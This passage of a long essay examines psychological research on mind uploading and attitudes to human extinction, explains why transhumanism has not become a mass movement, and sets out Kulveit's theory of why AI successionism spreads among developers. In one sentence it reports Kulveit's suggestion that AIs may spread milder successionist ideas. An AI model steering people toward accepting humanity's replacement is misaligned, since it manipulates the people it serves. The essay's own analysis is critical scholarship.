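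The science-fiction result held up much better. Interest in science fiction was the strongest predictor of willingness to use the group of five methods that included uploading, and younger people were more willing too. Men were more willing than women, but this difference disappeared after the researchers allowed for interest in science fiction, as it had in Finland. Measured intelligence did not predict willingness after they allowed for age.

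In their 2022 study of the consequences people expect from enhancement, Grinschgl and colleagues found that participants who scored higher on openness to experience gave more negative answers about drugs, genetic selection and uploading, so people who dislike these technologies are not simply closed-minded. The correlations were between −0.17 and −0.22, and all the personality measures together explained at most 8% of the variation. Perhaps imaginative people can think of more ways for things to go wrong.

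### How bad would extinction be?

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) first asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said it would. They then tested a question of Parfit's about how bad it would be, which compares three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Nearly everyone ranks these in that order, from best to worst. Parfit's question is whether the step from no catastrophe to 80% dead is worse than the step from 80% to 100%.

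If only the deaths matter, the first step is four times as bad. With eight billion people alive, it kills 6.4 billion, and the second step kills another 1.6 billion. But the second step also ends humanity's future, since the survivors of a smaller catastrophe could rebuild. Schubert and his colleagues call extinction "uniquely bad" for anyone who considers the second step worse. They put the question to 1,251 British and 855 American adults, each of whom read one of five versions:

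| Version | Extinction uniquely bad (UK) | Extinction uniquely bad (US) |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| It kills zebras instead | 44% | 35% |
| It makes people sterile instead | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people, with a reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% |
| It kills people, but if any survive, humanity will have a long and wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

In the first version, most people seem to have been thinking of the victims. The researchers expected people to focus less on the immediate harm if the victims were animals, and they chose zebras because losing them would probably have little effect on humans. Sterilisation, which ends the human line without killing anybody, also made more British participants consider extinction uniquely bad. The increase among Americans was smaller and could be due to chance. A short reminder about the long term roughly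 doubled the share who considered extinction uniquely bad in both countries, so many people who don't mention humanity's future may not have thought of it.

In the last version, humanity recovers from the smaller catastrophe and enters a future without war, crime or sadness. Most people then thought that losing the future was worse than losing 80% of those alive. In a sample of Oxford students, the share who thought so rose from 37% in the plain version to 77% in this one. Of the people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, 86% thought extinction uniquely bad even in the plain version, though only 28 of them answered that question.

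Responses to the wonderful future show that people's judgement of extinction depends partly on what would be lost. But unlike the plain version, this one describes a future that is long as well as happy, and participants also read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so we cannot tell which of these details changed their judgement. The percentages in the table also leave out the 8 to 22% of each group who did not rank the three outcomes as expected. Some of them had probably made a mistake, but they would also include anyone who thought extinction was the *best* outcome.

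Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked people about extinction within the next hundred years. Across two American samples and one Chinese sample, totalling 579 people, 66% to 70% called it bad, 7% to 9% called it good and the rest said it was neither. In one study, American participants gave the highest ratings to three reasons why extinction would be bad: the loss of all human progress, our duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. Another American sample thought a painless extinction was less bad than a painful one but still bad on average, so a successionist who promised a painless end would not meet all their objections.

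The same research suggests that calculations may not change many minds. Coleman and colleagues trained some participants for ten to fifteen minutes in expected-value calculations like the earlier bet on conscious successors. Afterwards, these participants gave preventing extinction no higher priority, relative to healthcare, education and other public concerns, than an untrained group did. In a separate experiment with 1,000 Americans, the researchers lowered the median probability at which people said extinction should become society's top priority from 20% to 9.5%, but this did not change people's priorities either. The bet on successors might change just as few minds about replacing humanity, although these experiments did not test views on replacement.

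### Extinction with heirs

None of these extinction experiments included artificial heirs. Everyone in the wonderful future is human, so a person who cares about happiness and a person who cares about humanity would give the same answer. An experimenter could distinguish the two concerns by giving two groups different versions of the outcome in which everybody dies. One group would read that nothing follows, and the other that conscious machines remember us, carry on our science and art, and have the same long and happy future that humans would have had.

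If far fewer people in the second group thought extinction uniquely bad, most of them apparently valued a good future whoever lived in it, but if the share hardly changed, they wanted the future to be human. Some participants might not believe that machines could be happy, so the experimenter would need to ask about that separately. Until somebody runs such an experiment, we can only guess whether the public would accept a worthy successor more readily than an empty planet.

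### The reversal test

Some transhumanists think much of the resistance is *status quo bias*, a preference for the way things are just because they are that way. In 1989 the economist Jack Knetsch gave one group of students a coffee mug and offered to exchange it for a bar of chocolate, and 89% kept the mug. Another group started with the chocolate, and 90% kept it. When a third group could choose either, 56% took the mug. Few students can have strongly preferred one to the other, so most must have kept what they had because they already had it.

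Bostrom and Ord proposed a way to detect this bias in ethics in their 2006 paper "The Reversal Test". Suppose a man opposes a safe treatment that would raise everyone's intelligence a little, because he thinks the overall results would be bad. The test is to ask him whether it would be good if something in the water made everyone slightly *less* intelligent. He will almost certainly say no. He then believes that the present level is better than either a slightly higher or a slightly lower one. This would be a remarkable coincidence, and he needs to explain it. If he can't, we have reason to suspect that he prefers the present level only because he is used to it.

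Someone who opposes both raising and lowering human intelligence may well have an explanation. Evolution might have balanced intelligence against some other trait, such as the ease of giving birth. Change might also be expensive or risky, so it could be better to stay where we are even if our current level is not ideal. Bostrom and Ord added the double reversal test to deal with the expense and risk of change. Suppose a chemical in the water is about to damage everyone's brain, and doctors prevent this with a permanent treatment that keeps intelligence where it is. Years later the chemical disappears, but the treatment still works, so people will gradually become cleverer than before. Should we pay for another treatment to stop this? Someone who says no has accepted the higher intelligence, and so cannot have been opposing it for its own sake.

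The test works well against blanket opposition to small enhancements. It is a much weaker argument for radical ones, because it concerns only the direction in which we should move from here. A little more memory could be good even if a thousand times as much would not be, just as someone who is cold in a room at 15°C may want it warmer, but not 60°C.

The test is hard to apply to replacement, because replacement does not mean having more or less of something. Even if one treats the number of humans as the quantity, someone who opposes reducing it to zero might prefer six billion or ten billion to the current eight, so they need not explain why the current number happens to be ideal.

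A closer equivalent swaps the starting points, as Knetsch did with the mugs. Imagine that happy machines already fill the world, and that humans could take their place and live equally good lives. Someone who would keep the humans in our world and the machines in theirs is favouring whoever is already there. The reason may be status quo bias, Cohen's view that we have special reason to preserve existing valuable things, or respect for the rights of those who would be replaced. Someone who would choose humans in both worlds has no status quo bias, though a successionist might call them a speciesist.

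The people judging replacement would also be the ones to lose by it. In the original test, the man would share in the extra intelligence, so his refusal is puzzling. Replacement is more like asking a family to give up its house to strangers who would enjoy it more. Self-interest is enough to explain why the family would refuse, without any bias. But self-interest isn't a complete answer to Shiller, because he asks which world would be better overall, and the family could admit that the strangers would be happier in the house. His plan is also voluntary, so nobody would be forced out early, though people would still lose the human future that many of them want.

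### Can psychology show that the dislike is mistaken?

The research on uploading mostly explains why some people object more than others, not why people object at all. Differences in nerves may explain why some people mind burns more than others, but everybody has a good reason to avoid being burned. Similarly, even if purity norms predicted exactly who hated the idea of replacement most, people might still dislike it mainly because they want themselves, their children and their way of life to continue.

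A feeling can also have an unflattering cause and still be right. Suppose a widow feels sick at the sight of a robot that looks and talks like her dead husband. Her disgust may come from an instinct that evolved to keep people away from corpses, but she is still right that the robot is not the man she married. The disgust does not prove this, so she would need other reasons to convince anyone who did not feel it.

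The repugnance that Kass trusted is an unreliable guide because it can fade with time. *Socio-technical context for insertable devices* notes that eyeglasses were once controversial, and people now accept pacemakers, which go much deeper into the body. But people have also got used to slavery and public executions, so if our grandchildren feel comfortable about being replaced, that won't prove they are right.

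Explaining where a belief came from discredits it only if people would have held it whether or not it was true. The Finnish experiments may not show this. Changing the details of the upload did not change people's judgements, but those details may have been irrelevant to their reasons. The results about the afterlife give even less reason to dismiss people's judgements. Someone who believes that the soul leaves the body at death has a reason to doubt that the scientist is in the computer, and a critic would have to argue about souls, not just cite a correlation, to show that the reason is bad.

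Approval is also linked to psychological traits. *The dark path to eternal life* (Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues, 2021) used answers from the same 1,007 people as the afterlife study. Those who approved of uploading scored higher on Machiavellianism, a tendency to be calculating and manipulative, with a correlation of 0.18. They were also more willing to harm one person to save several, with a correlation of 0.26. The researchers had predicted a link with psychopathy and turned to Machiavellianism after that link proved weak, so the Machiavellianism result needs confirming in a new sample. The correlation is also small, and many people who approve of uploading are not manipulative.

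Dismissing people for their motives doesn't show whether an upload would be the same person as the original, or whether a world of happy machines would be better than ours. If squeamishness is a reason to dismiss opponents, then being manipulative or afraid of dying is a reason to dismiss supporters. The same motive can also lead to different conclusions about different kinds of succession. A man terrified of death may welcome uploading because it offers him more life, but he has just as strong a motive to oppose replacement, which offers him none.

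## Why has no mass movement formed?

Public dislike of these ideas only partly explains why they have no mass movement. In Pew's survey, 13% of Americans thought brain chips would be good for society, and large movements have started with less support. Yet transhumanist and cryonics organisations together have only about ten thousand members. Sociologists and critics have blamed competition from religion, the kind of people who join, quarrels among supporters, and organised opposition.

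### Competing with the churches

The sociologist William Sims Bainbridge argues in *The Transhuman Heresy* (2005) that transhumanism threatens established religions because it, too, offers eternal life. In his view, when people cannot get a reward they badly want, they accept a promise of it instead. Nobody could provide eternal life, so priests promised it from a supernatural source, and churches came to guard their monopoly on the promise. A technology that defeated death would put churches out of business. He therefore predicted that all but the most secular forms of religion would condemn transhumanism.

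To begin testing this, he gave 435 people seven short stories and asked whether each character's plan was good or bad. In one, a brain surgeon has his mind scanned into a computer by a process that will destroy his brain. Bainbridge found his participants at a transhumanist conference, religious colleges and a secular university. The table gives the share who called a plan good:

| Plan | No doubt that God exists | Some doubt |
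|---|---|---|
| Being frozen until medicine improves | 13% | 28% |
| Having one's mind scanned into a computer | 10% | 28% |
| Cloning oneself | 5% | 19% |
| Putting tiny robots in the blood to repair it | 46% | 57% |
| Average of all seven stories | 26% | 39% |

Believers were less likely than doubters to approve of each plan, as Bainbridge expected. But the sample was not random, and the people from the transhumanist conference were probably mostly doubters, which would have widened the gap. Most doubters rejected the more radical plans too. If every believer had answered as the doubters did, average approval would have risen only from about 32% to 39%. Trust in science made at least as much difference as faith did, with average approval at 42% among people with a great deal of confidence in the scientific community and 25% among those with hardly any.

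Some believers' comments fit the theory well. One wrote that God already gives eternal life through Jesus, so this person needed no other source of it. Others objected that a computer could not hold a soul, which means they doubted the technology would work rather than defending religion's monopoly on eternal life.

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, thinks the resemblance to religion helps to make these ideas popular. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), he identifies three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief: people feel alienated in this world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect purified bodies to live in there. He finds the same pattern in Moravec and in the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the "Singularity", a time when machine intelligence very quickly surpasses ours. For them, the body holds us back, the new world is virtual, and uploading makes people fit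 to enter it. Both men also expect the dead to return as detailed simulations.

The story has found an audience. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) describes a survey in which 30% of robotics enthusiasts had read at least one book of this kind. More than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on the first graduate programme at Singularity University, which Kurzweil helped to found. Geraci thought that transhumanism could compete with traditional religions for followers. Sixteen years later, no major religion seems to have lost many people to it. Millions of people have enjoyed books and films about the end of the world without joining a movement based on them.

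Geraci's comparison with Japan also counts against religious competition as the main explanation. When Japanese factories installed their first industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals to welcome them. If hostile churches were the main obstacle to transhumanism, it should have flourished in Japan, or in the Czech Republic and Estonia, where most people have no religion. No mass movement has formed in any of these countries.

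### New churches and an old one

Some transhumanists have founded churches to compete directly with religion. In 2004 the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt started Terasem, which teaches that death is optional and God is technological. It encourages people to store detailed records of their personalities, from which future software might revive them. Prisco's Turing Church has no buildings or clergy and exists mainly online. According to First Things' *Give Me That New Transhumanist Religion*, he hoped his ideas would give people meaning, peace and happiness, and thought the great religions that used to provide these were showing "some fatigue".

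Mercer and Trothen, in *"New" New Religious Movements*, doubt that transhumanism as a whole is an organised religious movement. It works through conferences, think tanks and online communities, with weak boundaries and no central authority. The newest religious offshoot they list, the Church of Molt, is for AIs rather than humans.

Loose groups are easy to join and easy to leave. Many sociologists of religion think strict churches do better, because a church that demands time and money loses its half-hearted members and the rest get more from one another. Bainbridge seems to have drawn a similar lesson. In an essay on the website of the IEET, a transhumanist think tank, he argues that building a galactic civilisation may take a new religion that requires "extreme discipline", which neither Terasem nor the Turing Church asks of its members.

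The Mormon Transhumanist Association attached itself to an existing faith. In a comment in Wayfare, one member explains that members affirm that science and technology are "among the means ordained of God" for achieving resurrection and eternal life. This is easier for Mormons to accept than for most Christians because Mormon doctrine teaches that people can become like God and that spirit is a kind of matter. In an interview for Scholars & Saints' *Mormon Transhumanism*, the anthropologist Jon Bialecki also points to the idea that God works miracles by technical skill, without suspending the laws of nature.

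People join the Mormon Transhumanist Association for more than its doctrine. *Machines for Making Gods* (2022), Bialecki's ethnography of the association, found many devout members, but also some who had fallen out with the church over sexuality, its racial history or doubts about its past. In much of Utah and the surrounding region, leaving the church may damage a person's relations with family and neighbours. The book describes how the association has relieved some of this pressure by letting members keep their friends and their scientific beliefs, and discuss their doubts with people who share them.

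This approach has probably helped with recruitment. If most of the association's thousand or so members are among the seven million Mormons in the United States, about one American Mormon in 7,000 belongs. Even if all ten thousand people in the groups counted earlier lived in the United States, they would be only one American in 34,000. But the association also admits people who are not Mormons, and its members live in places where many people work in technology, so religion may not explain all of the difference.

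The association is still tiny, and Rodney Stark's theory of religious growth may explain why. Stark argued that new religions succeed when, among other things, they have a charismatic leader, a high birth rate, and volunteers who teach the young and seek converts. Lemasters (2024), in *Religious Transhumanism as a New Religious Movement*, thinks these conditions are inadequate for the Mormon transhumanists, who can reach people through the internet. He proposes that such groups last if they fit the dominant religion, back the right technologies, promise something that neither religion nor technology can provide alone, and win over dissatisfied members of an established faith.

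However, Lemasters also reports that the association has few members and does not emphasise recruitment. This is what we would expect from Stark's theory, so the case does not refute it. Lemasters's conditions may explain why the association has survived, but that is a separate question from why it has stayed small.

It may also be too early to judge. Stark estimated that early Christianity grew by about 40% a decade. At that rate, a group of a thousand would have about 29,000 members after a century and would take about two hundred years to reach a million. The World Transhumanist Association is only twenty-eight years old, so its small size does not prove that its ideas could never attract a mass following. However, nothing suggests that transhumanist groups are growing steadily as fast as early Christianity did.

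### Who joins and what they get

Transhumanism spread through a few overlapping networks. In *Transhumanism* (2022), the anthropologist Farman describes cryonics as the movement's main point of entry. From the 1960s, cryonics attracted science-fiction readers, space enthusiasts, physicists and computer scientists. Many of them met again in California in the late 1980s and 1990s, first through a space-exploration group and then through More's Extropians. Farman says the membership has remained overwhelmingly white, mostly male, and mostly British or American. Bialecki describes secular transhumanism similarly.

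Farman thinks the movement's members are mostly white men partly because it values personal freedom so highly and pays so little attention to racism, colonialism and class. A person who can't afford a doctor may see little to gain from a campaign for the right to an artificial body. But members recruiting their friends could have produced much the same membership whatever the movement's ideas, since engineering and science fiction were already full of white men. It is hard to separate these causes using Farman's evidence.

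The association's own surveys have a similar limitation because they reached only its members. It conducted them in the 2000s, while the sociologist James Hughes was helping to run it. An article on Metanexus uses the results to argue that many transhumanists saw no conflict with spirituality, although most were atheists. To find out why a movement is small, a researcher would also have to ask people who heard about it and stayed away, or who joined and left.

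Russia offers a partial test of the claim that American individualism puts people off. In *Freeze, die, come to life*, Bernstein (2015) studied Russian transhumanists who freeze the dead and plan to move consciousness into robotic bodies. According to Farman's summary of her research, they, like Fedorov, care more about kinship and the collective than Americans do, yet they have not built a mass movement either. Russia differs from the United States in many other ways, including how freely people can organise, but individualism is not the only obstacle.

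Most large movements give ordinary members something soon. A union can win a pay rise, and a church can provide friends, music and help when someone is ill. A cryonics member pays for decades towards something that may happen after death. Jeremy Cohen (2021) studied one exception, People Unlimited, an Arizona group whose members believe they need not die. They meet regularly, which can provide company whether or not the belief is true. We know less about everyday life in other groups. Langford, in *Review of On Not Dying*, notes that Farman's book about cryonics mainly analyses secular ideas about death and says less about what people in cryonics do from day to day.

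The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why people who want the same thing often fail to organise. If a campaign for longer life succeeds, people who never joined it will be able to buy the treatment too. One extra member barely changes its chance of success, so each person has a reason to let others do the work. Unions and churches overcome this problem by offering some benefits only to members, but transhumanist groups have few such benefits to offer.

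Successionists have even less to offer supporters. Someone who campaigned for humanity's replacement would get no treatment or pay rise, only the satisfaction of having helped. Successionists may not need a campaign, since companies are already building more capable AI for other reasons. The lack of a mass movement is therefore only weak evidence that successionists are failing.

### Divided allies, rich friends

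People who expect to go beyond humanity want things that are hard to combine. Those who hope to merge with machines would lose what they wanted if separate machines replaced us first, so on this point they are closer to de Garis's Terrans than to Faggella. Even Faggella and Verdon, who would both accept separate successors, disagree about how fast to go. A mass movement needs shared demands, and it is hard to think of a law that all these people would support.

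They also disagree about religion and politics. According to Metanexus, many members of the World Transhumanist Association thought that nobody could be both a transhumanist and a theist. Bernstein found that Russian transhumanists disputed whether a person is more than a body. Hughes has tried to distance the socially progressive transhumanism he favours from Silicon Valley's billionaires. But quarrels don't necessarily keep a movement small. Socialists and Protestants split repeatedly while gaining millions of followers.

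Torres and Gebru put much more weight on the billionaires. They argue that the schools of thought they call TESCREAL descend partly from eugenics and give rich technologists a noble-sounding reason for building AI that puts other people at risk. Farman makes the related complaint that Peter Thiel, an early Facebook investor who has funded research on defeating death, has also backed Donald Trump and reportedly donated to a group that campaigns against immigration.

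Transhumanism's association with billionaires may well repel people who might otherwise have been sympathetic. Rich donors can also weaken a movement because an organisation funded by a few people has little need to recruit thousands who pay dues. But transhumanism was already small in the early 1990s, before these donors had made their fortunes. Socialist parties and churches have also taken money from rich patrons without losing their mass following. Nobody seems to have tested whether people like the ideas less after hearing which billionaires support them.

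### Organised opposition

Some American evangelicals opposed transhumanism long before most people had heard of it. *Secularizing Demons* (O'Donnell, 2016) describes a loose network around the writer Thomas Horn, who warned that genetic engineers would create demonic hybrids of humans, angels, animals and plants. Its members see transhumanism as a new Tower of Babel and trace it back to the serpent in Eden, who told Eve "ye shall be as gods". O'Donnell considers them fringe, but since 2012 they have helped run a yearly prophecy conference with a thousand tickets, so its audience may be about as large as the Mormon Transhumanist Association.

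Many believers do not share this hostility. Hughes (2007) acknowledges that many religious people are sceptical or hostile, but argues that almost every faith is compatible with some part of transhumanism. He thinks Buddhism and liberal Christianity are especially open to it, and expects believers to work enhancement technologies into their own theologies. If he is right, religions may adopt parts of transhumanism instead of fighting it, which would also make a separate movement less likely.

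The opposition became much broader in 2025. In September, the Republican senator Josh Hawley told a conference of nationalist conservatives that transhumanism was incompatible with American ideals. In October, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. Bengio signed it, as did Steve Bannon, a populist broadcaster who has attacked transhumanism for years, and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI. In 2026, Leo XIV criticised transhumanism in his encyclical, and secular humanists such as Samuel attacked successionism from the left.

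These people agree on little else. Bannon wants to defend the nation and Leo wants to defend the image of God, while Samuel rejects the idea of a fixed human nature that many religious critics rely on. But opponents can unite more easily than supporters because they only have to agree on what to prevent.

This broad opposition came too late to explain why transhumanism stayed small for its first thirty years. When More and Bostrom were founding their organisations, most people had no opinion of them. Opposition may prevent a mass movement from forming now, but it also introduces the ideas to people who would otherwise never have come across them, and a few of those people may like them.

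### Kulveit's five tensions

None of this explains why successionism seems to be more common among people who build AI. The evidence for this comes mostly from Critch's memory and Faggella's guest lists, so the pattern may partly reflect who collected the evidence and where. If the pattern is real, the best-known explanation is in Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, where he sets aside whether the ideas are true and asks why they spread.

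Kulveit starts from cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with one another or with what they do. When many people feel the same discomfort, he argues, an idea that relieves it can spread even if it is false. Nobody has to design such an idea. People constantly combine and alter the ideas around them, and the versions that make others feel better are more likely to catch on. He finds five sources of tension around AI:

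| Source of tension | Successionist idea that could relieve it |
|---|---|
| Developers know the arguments that AI is dangerous, but want to see themselves as good | Building a worthy heir is heroic |
| Superior machines will make human abilities and achievements matter less | The machines are our children, so we can be proud of what they do |
| It is dreadful to imagine a future without anything of value | Conscious AIs will make the future good, and humans were deeply flawed anyway |
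| People want to be on the winning side of history | Succession is inevitable |
| Technology has usually made life better, which conflicts with the warnings about AI | Succession is the next stage of progress |

(Kulveit groups the relieving ideas differently, so the pairing is approximate.)

Kulveit expects the pressure to be strongest for people who are socially close to the development of human-level AI, and to grow as it approaches. Successionism is only one way to relieve this pressure, and not the most common. A developer can also decide that the risk is low, that it is better for good people to build AI first, or that safety researchers need to be close to the work. Kulveit also thinks AIs may spread milder versions of successionism, such as talk of partnership between humans and machines or of "cosmic evolution".

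The account is plausible, but the classic experiment on dissonance makes it less clear that AI developers would be the ones to change their minds. In 1959 the psychologists Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had students do a boring task and then paid them to tell the next participant it was enjoyable. Students who received $1 later rated the task more favourably than those who received $20. The usual explanation is that $20 was a good enough reason to lie, so those students did not need to persuade themselves that they had told the truth.

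Many AI developers earn very large salaries. If money works as it did in the experiment, they can tell themselves that they do the job for the pay, and so have less need to believe that replacing humanity would be good. Kulveit could answer that few people want to think they are endangering the world for money, so a large salary might make the tension worse. Without data, the theory is consistent with either result.

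### San Francisco and the gods of mathematics

Another critic blames successionism on the culture of San Francisco, where much AI development takes place. The critic argues that people there see homelessness, addiction and an ineffective local government beside driverless cars and beautiful scenery, and can easily conclude that everything human is failing and everything else is wonderful.

The same critic points to "safetyism", the habit of restricting people's choices for the sake of safety, especially through impersonal procedures. After each scandal, institutions add rules so that nobody has to rely on one person's judgement. People who are used to this may be glad to let a machine decide, because then they can't be blamed.

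The third influence is a reverence for mathematics. A gifted child finds mathematics and programming easier to understand than people, works hard at them, wins prizes and gains power over the physical world. As an adult, the child may feel that whatever is best must also be pure and abstract, and that human beings are an imperfect version of it. The critic also feels this attraction, but replies that mathematics can describe how the world works without determining what we should value. The value of a beautiful proof may lie in the experience of the person looking at it.

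These explanations fit some successionists better than others. San Francisco can't be essential, because Sutton developed his views in Canada, Schmidhuber in Europe and Moravec in Pittsburgh, and Bernal was in Britain when he described his human zoo in 1929. Safetyism might explain why people would let an AI govern them, but it poorly explains Verdon, who despises caution, or Sutton, who wants decentralised cooperation instead of central control. Many successionists revere mathematics, but so do Bengio and Yudkowsky, who are among the fiercest opponents of replacing humanity. At most, these influences make the idea of succession easier to accept.

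### Can the same story explain any belief?

A commenter on Kulveit's essay objected that somebody could write a very similar one about AI safety. Fear of AI can also be rewarding, because it can make people feel that they understand something enormous that others have missed and that they are heroes for trying to prevent it. Even near-certainty of disaster can be comforting, since further bad news hardly matters and nobody can blame you for failing. Kulveit accepted part of this and said he had similar concerns about how belief in doom spreads. If both sides' beliefs bring psychological relief, we cannot use that relief to judge which side is right.

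The commenter also thought it bad form to explain opponents' psychology before answering their arguments. Kulveit does give a short list of counterarguments, but in an appendix. Another reader defended the essay as a brilliant analysis of how someone could come to be a danger to the human race. That analysis could be accurate for some people without being accurate for most successionists.

Many successionists also show no sign of the distress that the theory requires. Sutton talks about pride and adventure, and some developers may have been so confident in progress that the warnings never troubled them. A defender of Kulveit could reply that they seem calm because the belief has already relieved their distress. But if distress before the belief and calm after it both count as support for the theory, testing it requires evidence from before people adopted the belief.

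Some people may simply have found the arguments convincing. Kulveit complains that successionists often avoid hard questions, such as what would make an AI morally valuable and who has the right to decide. That is fair criticism of many social media posts, but less fair to Shiller, who discussed several of these questions in 2017, when few people expected AI to transform the world soon. People who build AI also have more reason than most to read such arguments and to take the possibility of conscious machines seriously, so they might accept the conclusion more often even if they felt no tension.

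An even simpler explanation may be that people with unusual views about the future choose to work in AI. Someone who dreamed of superhuman minds as a teenager is more likely to become an AI researcher than someone who found the idea repellent. In a psychological study of attitudes to mind uploading, interest in science fiction was one of the best predictors of approval. If AI companies hire many science-fiction readers, they will employ more people with such views than a bank does, even if nobody changes their mind after joining.

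### What evidence would decide?

Researchers could test some explanations for why no mass movement has formed with fairly cheap experiments. They could describe the same transhumanist organisation to several thousand people, telling some that a billionaire funded it and others that its members did. If interest in joining hardly differed, the critics would have overestimated the damage that rich supporters do. Another version of the description could offer weekly meetings and practical help, to see whether people want community more than doctrine. To test Bainbridge's theory, researchers could ask random samples of people in religious and secular countries about his stories, adding one in which machines replace humanity.

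Finding out why successionism is commoner near AI development would take longer. Researchers would have to question computer science students before they chose a career, and then again every year or two. The explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | What the researchers should find |
|---|---|
| AI attracts people who already hold the view | Future AI developers favour succession more than their classmates do before they start work |
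| The view relieves tension | Support rises after people start building AI, especially among those who think it dangerous |
| Local culture encourages it | Support rises among people who move to San Francisco for any kind of work, and less among AI developers elsewhere |
| The arguments persuade people | Support rises after people read the arguments, whatever their job, and falls after they read good replies |

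More than one of these could be true, and the study would show how much each contributes. It should also measure distress before people adopt the view, and ask the same questions of people who come to fear AI. If their distress fell just as much when they became convinced that AI would bring disaster, the commenter's comparison between the two beliefs would look much stronger.

Even the claim that AI developers hold the view more often than other engineers do needs checking. If 5% of AI developers and 1% of other engineers hold it, a survey of about 280 people in each group would have a good chance of detecting the difference, provided they answered honestly, but those who fear for their jobs might not. One solution is to show half the participants four ordinary statements, show the other half the same four plus one welcoming humanity's replacement, and ask everyone only *how many* they agree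 with. If the averages were 2.00 and 2.05, about 5% would agree with the extra statement, and nobody would have revealed their own view. But the other four answers add so much random variation that each half would need around six thousand AI developers to detect a figure that small.
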